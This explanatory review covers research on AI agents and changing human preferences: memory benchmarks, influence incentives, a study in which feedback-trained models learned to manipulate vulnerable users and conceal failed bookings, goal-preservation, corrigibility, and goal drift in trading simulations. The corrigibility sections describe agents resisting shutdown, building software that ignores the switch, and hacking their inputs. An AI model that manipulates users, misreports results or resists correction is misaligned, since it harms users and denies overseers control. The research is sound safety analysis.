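Many newer language-model agents keep a record of each user's preferences outside the model, which they can update without retraining the model. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents use such records as preferences change. The test has 56 fictional users, who ask for help with deliveries, local services and travel. Their histories cover more than four years and 2,093 interactions on average. About 20% of the interactions are misleading, such as orders placed for somebody else.

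Each user's preferences change about 48 times. On average, 36 of these changes add a preference, 7.5 remove one and 4.8 modify one. An agent that only added to its notes could handle about three quarters of the changes, but would keep following preferences that the user had dropped. Some changes don't appear in the history. For example, preferences connected with pregnancy end when the pregnancy does, so the agent has to anticipate the change.

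Chen and colleagues gave the agents access to the histories in three ways. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score with the full history.

| Claude Opus 4.6's access to the history | Average success rate | Succeeded in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 50.3% | 33.7% |
| A summary that the agent rewrites as new records arrive | 45.4% | 25.9% |
| A search for the past records most similar to the request | 43.0% | 29.9% |

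These scores depend on applying a user's preferences as well as tracking how they change, and agents have trouble with both. Even when Chen and colleagues gave the agents an accurate list of the user's current preferences, the best model families scored only a little over 50%. The users and their histories are artificial, and another language model played the users and graded the results.

One case shows that the form of an agent's memory matters, because searching by similarity can bring back outdated preferences and miss ones that still hold. In March 2027, in the test's fictional calendar, a user switched from spicy food to light Cantonese food. The agent that rewrote its summary recorded the switch, but in June the search-based agent's top results were still spicy meals from 2026. Three months later, when she asked for a Cantonese dessert, its top result was a spicy order from 2023. The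 agent still chose a suitable dessert, but it failed the task by picking a shop rated 4.0, because its search had missed her unchanged preference for shops rated at least 4.3.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, describes the same danger more generally. An old summary can override fresh evidence if it matches the request more closely, and a stored preference can silently determine what an agent orders or books. An agent that follows an outdated preference is making an error, even though it is doing what the user once asked.

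Rewriting the memory more often is not a complete solution. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment in which a memory that a language model repeatedly condensed helped an agent at first, but eventually made it perform worse than an agent with no memory. They recommend that each record include its source and date, who may use it and whether it has been replaced. An agent should also be able to withdraw a record and undo later changes that relied on it. They found that researchers had paid more attention to storing and retrieving information than to correcting or removing it.

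Agents can also learn what a person wants by asking. In one VitaBench task, a user who likes strong coffee in the morning and weak coffee in the afternoon orders coffee for a meeting without giving the time, so the agent should ask when the meeting is. Claude models averaged 27.4% on tasks that required seeking missing information, compared with 46.0% on personalised tasks.

The agent can use the tea drinker's odds to decide when to ask which drink they want. Suppose the penalty is 10 for serving the wrong drink and 1 for asking. The agent should then ask whenever the more likely drink has over a 10% chance of being wrong. After five teas, the learner that allows for change estimates about a 7% chance that the person will prefer coffee next time, so it serves tea. If the person then chooses coffee once, its estimate that they now prefer coffee rises to 22%, so it should ask. The static learner's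 estimate is only 0.4% at that point, and it would have to see four coffees before asking seemed worthwhile.

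## Whose preferences count when a system can change them, from 2024

A system that learns what its owner wants may also change what the owner wants. An assistant that keeps serving coffee can turn a tea drinker into a coffee drinker, and coffee will then be the right thing to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a more troubling case. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food.

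It is unclear which request the assistant should follow. But if its designers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, its best strategy may be to soothe her worries about her health until she eats badly and is truly content, an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

### A model of influence

Carroll and colleagues model such cases as a dynamic reward Markov decision process, which has five parts: (S, Θ, A, T, {R_θ}). S is the set of states, A the system's actions, and Θ the possible values of the reward parameter θ. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). The transition function

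T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

gives the probability of the next state and the next θ together, so the system's action can affect both. θ includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods for learning rewards from people cannot reliably separate them.

A policy is optimal with respect to a given θ if it maximises the expected sum of R_θ over all steps, including steps when the person has a different θ. Carroll and colleagues call a process "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach.

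In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which make him a conspiracy theorist or keep him one. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original outlook. Bob's rating of each action depends on his outlook.

| Bob's outlook | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The user's original preferences imply that the system should never show him conspiracy theories, even if he has come to believe them, while a conspiracy theorist's preferences imply that it should always show them. The process is therefore normatively ambiguous.

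State augmentation does not remove the ambiguity, because it scores each moment by Bob's outlook at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward. Over H steps, showing Bob the theories at every step earns −100 + 100(H − 1), while doing nothing earns 10H.

| Number of steps | Always show the theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

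For any horizon above two steps, a system that maximises real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Bob's ratings before and after the change have no common scale, so the fact that 800 is greater than 100 doesn't show that he gains from it. He could also exaggerate his ratings. Over ten steps, he could prevent the change by rating the first exposure below −800. As a conspiracy theorist, he could then raise his later ratings in response, and this back-and-forth would have no natural limit.

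Adding up ratings can favour influencing a person even when they prefer inaction both before and after being influenced. Suppose a person originally rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and after being influenced rates them at 25 and 20. Over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50, but influencing the person for nine steps and then choosing inaction earns 185.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences a person if it changes how θ is likely to develop from how it would develop if the system did nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if all its optimal policies influence the person, even if only as a side effect.

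The table compares eight objectives. Each system maximises the expected value of the quantity shown. rₜ(θ) stands for R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), the reward at step t as evaluated by θ, and P₀ is a probability under inaction.

| Objective | Quantity maximised | Similar existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σₜ rₜ(θₜ) | Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to increase engagement |
| Final | Σₜ rₜ(θ_H) | Human feedback given after reading a whole answer |
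| Initial | Σₜ rₜ(θ₀) | Learning a reward model once, then optimising it over long interactions |
| Natural-shift | Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) rₜ(θ) | Some earlier proposals for safer recommenders |
| Constrained real-time | Σₜ rₜ(θₜ), using only policies that leave the development of θ as it would be under inaction | None; new in the paper |
| Myopic | rₜ(θₜ), one step at a time | Most deployed recommenders |
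| Privileged | Σₜ rₜ(θ\*) for one chosen θ\* | Methods that try to correct for people's biases |
| ParetoUD | No single sum; every θ must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | None; new in the paper |

The objectives match existing methods only approximately, and the match depends on what counts as a step. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles the final objective if each word-like unit of an answer is a step, and the myopic objective if each complete reply is a step.

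Real-time reward scores each moment by the preferences the person has at the time. Final reward is based only on the preferences they end up with, since people often understand a choice better afterwards. But leaving out their earlier preferences gives the system an even stronger incentive to influence them. In Bob's case, final reward favours influencing him even when there is only one step, because he will rate that step at 100 once he has changed. Carroll and colleagues interpret flattery by language models as a result of this kind of incentive, since an answer can earn a good rating by persuading the reader as well as by being good.

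Judging everything by the person's initial preferences seems to remove the incentive to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike the life and rate every step of it at −10.

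An assistant that follows Derek's initial preferences should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though a hundred steps as an unhappy poet would total −1,000 by the ratings he gives at the time. Its objective ignores changes in his preferences, but it still changes them, because living the life he wanted makes him stop wanting it. An assistant that maximized real-time reward would leave Derek alone, but that objective fails with Bob.

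Initial reward can also lock preferences in. If Bob already believed conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him, and would steer him back if he began to doubt them. Retraining the system later might not help, because Bob would probably still say he wanted to see them.

The natural-shift objective uses the preferences the person would have had without the system, so it allows for ordinary growth and changes of mind. But Derek would have remained ambitious without the assistant, so this objective also pushes him into poetry. The constrained objective rules out such influence, but it would also stop a tutor or a therapy chatbot from changing people in ways they welcome.

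A myopic system ignores the future, so it has no reason to change someone for the sake of a later reward. It can still influence people when doing so brings an immediate reward, and it still pushes Derek, because his present self approves of the next step. The privileged objective requires someone to decide which preferences are correct. These might be the preferences of an ideally informed person, but nobody can observe those. Choosing Derek's ambition as θ\* would again make him an unhappy poet.

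ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", accepts a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward evaluated by θ. Among such policies, it chooses one that no other acceptable policy improves on for some θ without being worse for another. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor's present self and both future selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. It does not need to compare the selves' scales.

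The drawback is that the system's behavior must be acceptable under every reachable θ, so a system that can change people in more ways has more outlooks to satisfy. Often, only inaction meets this requirement. It can also be unclear what inaction means for a system such as a video site, which has to show something. Carroll and colleagues admit that their choice of default content in one example is somewhat arbitrary.

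No objective of this kind can rely on the ratings alone. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she does not want to be nudged, but once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her ratings are identical to Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. The table shows what each objective recommends if Bob starts with his original outlook, Derek starts out ambitious and Diana starts out tired.

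| Objective | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time, over more than two steps | Convert him | Leave him alone | Nudge her |
| Final | Convert him | Push him until the last step | Nudge her |
| Initial, natural-shift or myopic | Leave him alone | Push him | Leave her alone |
| Constrained real-time or ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |
| Privileged | Depends on θ\* | Depends on θ\* | Depends on θ\* |

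Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob. A general rule that uses only the structure of the problem has to treat the two cases alike. A designer can choose the energised Diana and the original Bob as θ\*, but the reason for those choices has to come from outside the model.

### Short and long horizons

Designers sometimes try to prevent influence by making a system plan less far ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that partly supports this approach. It applies to a deterministic process with finitely many states and two values of θ, where one action permanently changes θ. If the best average real-time reward is higher after the change than without it, then every optimal policy for real-time reward makes the change when the horizon is long enough.

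The proof uses the fact that any loss from making the change occurs only once. Suppose a person's reward is 10 per step now and would be 11 after the change, but the step that makes the change has a reward of −500. Over H steps, the total is 10H without influence and −500 + 11(H − 1) with it. The total with influence is larger once H exceeds 511. A bigger one-off loss only increases the number of steps needed before influence gives the higher total.

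Short horizons create a different problem. Suppose a recommender earns a reward of 2 for each step it shows ordinary news. Clickbait earns 3 once, but the user then loses trust and later items earn nothing. Clickbait is best over one step, but over ten steps, showing it first earns 3 in total, while showing news throughout earns 20. The system would still do best to show clickbait at the final step, when no later rewards depend on the user's trust. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

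Lengthening the planning horizon can remove one kind of influence and introduce another. A system that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait might learn to make users addicted because this increases its reward. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. A recommender may choose each video separately, but if it chooses the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and its developers repeatedly retrain it on the results, its behaviour can approach that of a long-horizon planner. Carroll and colleagues show this under idealised conditions that include accurate predictions.

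### Tests of learned influence

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models learn to influence the people who rate them. They repeatedly trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users in about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

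| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation | Support for giving in | To encourage the user |
| A booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | Not mentioning the error | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and having a good experience | To leave out the risks |
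| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The third situation comes closest to changing what someone wants, but Williams and colleagues wrote the good experience into the simulation, a set-up they call unrealistic.

They then made only 2% of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Such a small group can be enough because the model can distinguish these users by their descriptions, so it gains their approval without losing anyone else's. Average scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not differ.

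Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect on the therapy model, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some situations. In the booking task, however, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of making them. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction about long horizons.

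The simulated users had no lasting preferences that training could change, so the study shows only that a model can learn to exploit people's ratings, which is part of the problem that Carroll and colleagues describe.

Evidence from real platforms has the opposite limitation, because it shows effects on people but often not on their preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews two older experiments on Facebook. In one, with 689,003 users, changing which posts people saw altered the emotions they expressed. In the other, people randomly assigned to stop using Facebook before the 2018 US elections consumed less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The second design resembles a comparison with inaction, and polarisation is closer to a preference than clicks are.

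*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment, followed a temporary campaign to promote social good on a platform. The recommender learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and changed what it showed them, so their engagement remained different after the campaign ended. Much of the evidence suggests that this difference lasted because the recommender had changed, rather than because the campaign had simply persuaded users. Lasting changes in behaviour are therefore weak evidence that people want something new, because the system may just be showing them different things.

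Over time, the two effects can reinforce each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn from human preferences that earlier outputs have influenced. Personalising the models replaces one large echo chamber with a small one for each user. The loop complicates the method of Son and colleagues, who give recent comparisons more weight so that a model keeps up with changing preferences. If the model caused the change, the recent comparisons are the ones it has influenced most.

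### When a change is legitimate

Philosophers have long disagreed about how someone should choose when the choice will change what they want. Carroll and colleagues review several positions. Parfit discussed a "present aim theory", under which people should act on their current aims and give no special weight to future ones. Edna Ullmann-Margalit questioned whether such decisions can be rational, since they change the standard by which they are judged. L. A. Paul argued that such decisions have no rational basis.

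Richard Pettigrew (2019) proposed taking a weighted average of the utilities of a person's different selves. If Bob gives weight w to his original outlook and 1 − w to the conspiracy theorist's, then for a single step,

inaction is worth 10w − 100(1 − w), and influence is worth −100w + 100(1 − w).

Influence is better whenever w is below about 0.65, so it is better even when the weights are equal. The result also depends on the scales of the two sets of ratings, as it does with real-time reward.

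Carroll and colleagues raise two further difficulties. A person's ratings may already reflect how much they care about their other selves, so weighting the ratings would count that concern twice. And if people reassess the weights at each decision, their plans may be inconsistent. For example, if Bob always gives his current outlook a weight of 0.7, he refuses the theories before the change and demands them after it.

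A related debate concerns nudges, which are attempts by governments or firms to steer people's choices without forcing them. Paul and Cass Sunstein (2019) argued that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it made them better off. Bob's conversion passes this test because he approves of it once he is a conspiracy theorist. Pettigrew (2022) replied that people should approve of a nudge both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this idea from single nudges to whole policies.

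Pettigrew's version is less strict than it first seems because it uses people's overall judgements rather than their feelings at the moment. Tired Diana might give her energised self a weight of 0.5. The nudge is then worth 0 to her and inaction −45, so she can approve of the nudge while disliking it. If the original Bob gives the conspiracy theorist a weight of 0.1, influence is worth −80 to him and inaction −1, so he refuses. These weights add information missing from the original ratings and could explain why the two cases seem different.

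A person's approval of a change doesn't show how the change came about. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a view on which preferences should change when the reasons behind them do. Someone who chose philosophy because it was intellectual, and who no longer cares about that, might reasonably come to prefer carpentry, but probably not mathematical logic. An agent could ask what the person's reasons were and whether they still hold. Checking only that the new preferences are consistent would not be enough, because a successful deception can also leave someone with consistent preferences.

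Kanwal and Tran argue that designers should limit influence rather than try to avoid it, since any system that structures people's choices will affect what they want. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. One of their limits concerns conflict between these layers:

Σₜ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε,

where D measures how strongly the layers disagree about what to do, and ε is the most disagreement that the designers allow. A second limit applies to how much the person would object to the whole course of events when judging by their final preferences.

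Both limits have weaknesses. Alice's craving for fast food conflicts with her concern for her health, so a system could reduce the conflict by removing the concern. If it removed the concern completely, she would not object under her final preferences either. Final reward has the same weakness. These two limits would therefore need to be combined with others, such as limits on manipulation. Kanwal and Tran describe their model as a sketch and leave open how to measure the quantities in it.

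### Serving a role instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences at all. It criticises four common assumptions: that people act roughly as if they maximise a utility function, that rational agents must maximise expected utility, that a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many should satisfy their combined preferences.

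Their objections go beyond preference change. People may have values they cannot place on a single scale, and they often work out their preferences from reasons when they need to choose. Utility theory also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. Tan and colleagues still see a use for learned reward functions in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values.

For broader tasks, they propose that systems follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would aim to be a good assistant. A good human assistant might remind Alice of her earlier request, ask whether she still wants it to apply, and respect her answer. The assistant would not try to talk her out of worrying about her health to make her easier to please. Neither decision requires a formula for weighing Alice's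 earlier preferences against her present ones.

One objection is that people still have to choose the standards, and they will choose according to their preferences. Tan and colleagues distinguish between what a person would prefer all things considered and what the person judges acceptable as a standard. Someone in a bitter divorce might prefer an assistant that deceives their spouse, yet agree that assistants in general should not deceive people. Methods based on agreement use people's judgements about which standards are acceptable.

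Standards can also change, and widely used AI systems could influence how. Public negotiation at least gives people a chance to notice and contest that influence, whereas a private conversation may change one person's mind without anyone else knowing. But negotiation is slow, and an old standard may remain in force after most people have stopped accepting it.

Roles can be vague, too, so two people could agree that an assistant should respect autonomy and still disagree about whether it should enforce Alice's first request. Tan and colleagues propose handling disagreement in general with many systems that have different standards, instead of one standard for everything. Alice could then choose between a strict health coach and an assistant that always follows her latest instruction. This choice would help only if she made it before either system had influenced her.

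Standards of this kind also do not give a learner a single number to maximise, so results about regret and equilibrium do not apply to them directly. Designers could use these standards to limit which policies a system may consider, and still use rewards to choose among the permitted ones.

### Several systems and one person

Carroll and colleagues' model has one system and one person. They suggest extending it to the combined preferences of a group. A different extension is needed when several systems, each serving someone else, can influence the same person. The transition function then becomes

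T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a¹, …, aᴺ),

where aⁱ is the action of system i.

This changes what inaction means, because a system that does nothing leaves other systems free to influence the person. Suppose another company's system is already turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. From the second step on, he would have a conspiracy theorist's preferences even without his own assistant, so under the natural-shift objective the assistant should show him the theories too. Under the constrained objective, the assistant may not protect him, because that would change how his preferences develop.

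Competition can also give each system a reason to influence people even when nobody benefits overall. Suppose two shopping assistants work for rival brands and earn 5 each from the same customer. Pushing the customer towards one brand costs 1. If only one assistant pushes, it earns 7 after this cost and the other earns 2. If both push, each earns 4 after the cost. Each assistant does better by pushing, whatever its rival does, so both push and earn 4 instead of 5. Limiting each system's influence would not necessarily protect the customer, because many small pushes in the same direction can add up to a large change.

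In other games, mutual influence can help everyone. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the owners defected when they were indifferent to each other but cooperated when they cared enough. Suppose each owner's program can make the other owner care, raising that owner's α from 0 to 0.8. The material payoffs are as follows, with owner 1's first.

| | Program 2 leaves owner 1 alone | Program 2 makes owner 1 care |
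|---|---|---|
| Program 1 leaves owner 2 alone | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| Program 1 makes owner 2 care | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each program earns more for its own owner by influencing the other owner, whatever the other program does. Taken separately, each act of influence fails the test of unambiguous desirability because it leaves the influenced owner worse off by their original preferences. That owner falls from 1 to 0, or from 5 to 3 if the other owner has also been influenced. A regulator who examined the programs one at a time would therefore reject both. Together, however, the two acts pass the test, because each owner rises from 1 to 3 by their original preferences and from 1.8 to 5.4 by their new ones.

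## Whether an agent adopts a new goal: theory from 2008 and tests on language models

When an owner's interests change, the owner's program has to adopt a new goal to keep serving those interests, but a capable program might resist. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008), Omohundro predicted that almost all self-improving systems would protect their goals from modification.

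### Why an agent might protect its goal

Suppose the delivery program gives profit a weight of 0.8 and clean air a weight of 0.2, so it follows the profitable policy. If the owner lowers the weight on profit to 0.2, the program will follow the clean policy instead.

| | Daily value by the present goal | Daily value by the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal, follow the profitable policy | 8.4 | 3.6 |
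| Accept the new goal, follow the clean policy | 4.2 | 7.8 |

A program that evaluates both futures by its present goal scores the change as a loss of 4.2 a day. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, it would give up as much as 42 to prevent the change, even without a separate goal of staying the same. Information that the owner prefers the new goal would not alter this, because the program does not maximise the owner's approval.

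The argument assumes that an agent ranks possible futures by its goal, can predict how a different goal would change its behaviour, and judges that change by its current goal. The Ericsson supervisor made no predictions about its own priorities, so it had no basis for resisting when the operator changed them.

Omohundro expected capable agents to meet these assumptions eventually. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a presentation he gave in March 2008, describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could keep paying to travel in circles. A system that can rewrite itself would look for such flaws and remove them, until it behaved as if it maximised a single utility function. It would then guard that function, because any change to the function would affect all the system's later behaviour.

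Omohundro also lists exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to its own stored utility function, or an agent might delete part of a goal to save storage space. An agent might also change its goal to make a commitment. For example, if it comes to value revenge and lets others see this, it can deter attacks, even though taking revenge would leave it worse off.

Commitment matters especially in games. If both programs in a prisoner's dilemma change from α = 0 to α = 0.8, both benefit, even by their present goals, but a program that changes alone does worse. Each program therefore has a reason to accept a joint change and to resist changing alone.

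### Agents without a fixed goal

One objection is that agents need not have fixed goals. The circular travel argument shows a problem with holding certain preferences at the same time, but preferences can also change over time. Someone who pays to go to Memphis on Monday and pays to return on Friday may have changed their mind on Wednesday. The fares are wasted only if we have to judge both trips by the same ranking of preferences.

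An agent might also lack a separate utility function to guard. *The alignment stability problem*, an essay about systems that keep learning after deployment, accepts that a sufficiently intelligent agent would try to keep its goals. But if the agent has to balance many goals and continues to learn, its understanding of what they mean may shift even while it tries to keep them the same.

Designers could also build an agent that gives some weight to its future goals, as Pettigrew proposed for people. If the delivery program gives weight w to its present goal and 1 − w to the new one, then

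keeping the goal is worth 8.4w + 3.6(1 − w), and changing it is worth 4.2w + 7.8(1 − w).

The program accepts the change whenever w is below 1/2. However, it would also have a reason to adopt goals that are easy to satisfy.

In an assistance game, the robot's goal is to serve whatever preferences the person has, so learning about those preferences doesn't require a new goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, explain why such learning is not enough if the designers specify the wrong goal. Suppose they tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The system would have reason to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

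### How an agent judges a change to itself

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the goal-preservation argument holds. They imagined a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value.

Suppose the program earns 1 for a win and wins half its games. After the replacement, it would have no reason to play well and would win one game in ten. With a discount factor of 0.9, three kinds of agent would value the two options as follows, counting from the next game.

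| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that its behaviour will not change | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, taking the change in its behaviour into account | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its own goal, just as a system that maximises real-time reward replaces Bob's. The ignorant agent is indifferent to such changes, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent keeps its goal, and Everitt and colleagues proved that every optimal policy for such an agent avoids harmful changes of this kind. An earlier result, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that agents modify themselves only if this strictly increases their expected utility, a condition that Everitt and colleagues dropped.

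The proof covers changes to the utility function but not tampering with its inputs. A realistic program would not make its utility function return 1, but it might hack the chessboard software to report wins that never happened.

Realistic agents keep bad goals as firmly as good ones, so they resist designers who want to correct a mistake. If designers intend the utility function to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, because trying uncertain actions usually lowers its expected utility.

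### Compensating an agent for a change

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, considered a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system if it misbehaves. The system could respond by taking control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the system indifferent to the detonation, so that it would gain nothing by taking control.

The same idea applies to a switch between goals. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, gives three requirements. The agent should want to preserve the switch and its effect, even if it can modify itself. It should not want to prevent anyone from pressing the switch or to make anyone press it.

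Soares and colleagues studied a version in which the new goal is to shut down safely. Written for any two goals, the agent's utility is

U_old if nobody presses the switch, and U_new + f(a) if somebody does,

where a is the agent's earlier action and

f(a) = E[U_old | no press; a] − E[U_new | press; a].

The compensation f(a) makes a press and no press equally good for the agent. In the delivery example, the old goal is worth 8.4 without a press and the new goal is worth 7.8 after one, so f = 0.6. Without this compensation, the agent would try to prevent the press. If the designers doubled every number in the new goal, it would be worth 15.6, and the agent would try to cause a press unless f = −7.2.

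With the right compensation, the agent's expected utility is always E[U_old | no press; a], so it will not sacrifice anything to make a press more or less likely. Soares and colleagues would rather remove the incentive than penalize deception, because an agent with a penalty would still try to influence its owners in ways the penalty does not cover.

However, the formula gives the agent no reason to preserve the switch in anything it builds. Suppose the delivery program writes software to control the vans, and a version that obeys the switch lowers the delivery program's reward by 0.01 a day.

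| Software for the vans | Old goal, no press | New goal, after a press | Compensation | Total in either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the switch | 8.39 | 7.8 | 0.59 | 8.39 |
| Ignores the switch | 8.40 | 3.6 | 4.80 | 8.40 |

The program chooses the software that ignores the switch. If the owner later changes the goal, the vans keep following the profitable policy, but the larger compensation cancels this loss in the program's calculation.

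The agent also has a reason to "manage the news". Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it can build an arm that presses the switch whenever the coin lands tails. If the switch isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so E[U_old | no press; a] is 10 and the agent builds the arm. In more complex settings, such an agent might take wild gambles and arrange a press after every disappointing result.

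Soares and colleagues suggest a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this problem. They expect the failure to preserve the switch to be harder to fix, because it follows from the compensation itself. They also raise the possibility of abandoning utility maximisation.

Games add another difficulty because the right compensation depends on what happens to the other players' goals. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose an owner may change program 1 from α = 0 to α = 0.8.

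| What the other owner does with program 2 | Program 1 unchanged | Program 1 changed | Compensation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it at α = 0 | 1 | 4.0 | −3.0 |
| Changes it to α = 0.8 in any case | 5 | 5.4 | −0.4 |
| Changes it only if program 1 changes | 1 | 5.4 | −4.4 |

If the designers set the compensation at −3 and program 2 changes anyway, program 1 gets 2.4 if it changes too and 5 if it doesn't, so it has a strong reason to resist changing.

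### A trading simulation for language models

Language models have no written utility function that researchers can inspect, so researchers measure what the models do. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, placed models in charge of a fictional investment fund. Each model received a goal, such as maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The goal appeared in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to a model. At each step, which represented three months, the model read updates and bought or sold stocks.

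In some runs, the model also received messages that pushed it towards the other goal, such as emails from dissatisfied stakeholders, but none directly told it to change its goal. In other runs, the system prompt assigned a temporary goal first. For example, the model had to make money until the fund reached $5 billion and then start minimising emissions.

Arike and colleagues defined two drift scores, both between 0 and 1:

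drift through action = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_test),

drift through inaction = max(0, ψ_test − ψ_baseline).

Here φ is the share of the available money that the model invests in line with its assigned goal, and ψ is the share of its final portfolio that still suits the temporary goal. If a model invests 80% of the money in line with its assigned goal in an undisturbed run and 60% under pressure, its drift through action is 0.2.

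The scores are averages over 20 pairs of runs. Because negative differences count as zero, random variation alone can produce a positive average. For example, two pairs with differences of 0.1 and −0.1 would average 0.05. The large scores are too high to come from random variation alone.

With a plain system prompt, models told to maximise profit ended with drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. In the profit task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted more than their smaller, less capable counterparts. Stronger instructions that a model had only one goal and should ignore the other significantly reduced drift in every case.

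Temporary goals caused more drift, even with the stronger wording. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift through action in all 240 runs, including some with a first phase of 64 steps. It did sometimes keep a few old stocks. Models generally drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong stocks.

To look for the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token (a word-like unit of text). Most models then drifted much less, so length alone did not explain the results. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of replies, which suggests that models imitate the pattern of their own past behaviour. But the evidence is limited, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and a model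 that copied the random strings would get a high drift score without pursuing any other goal.

### Drift from another agent's record

In March 2026, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading tests with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They ran each trading experiment with ten random seeds and measured drift at each step t as

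GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned investments − misaligned investments) / total budget.

A model with 70% of its budget in suitable stocks and 30% in unsuitable ones scores 0.3. The score measures the current portfolio rather than a running total, so a model that corrects its mistakes can return to zero.

Menon and colleagues first pressured the models for 30 steps to pursue lower emissions instead of profit. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted, but GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, did.

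They then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps and gave its record to a newer model, which continued for ten more. Profit was still the goal in the system prompt, but the record showed an agent that had begun to favour green stocks. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini adopted this behaviour and generally moved further from the assigned goal. Versions of Claude and Gemini that reason at length before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. All these runs continued the same GPT-4o mini record, so a different record might have produced more or less drift.

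A model's resistance to pressure in its own run was therefore a poor predictor of its behavior after a handover. This matters when several agents share a long task. Menon and colleagues recommend monitoring the records that agents pass to each other.

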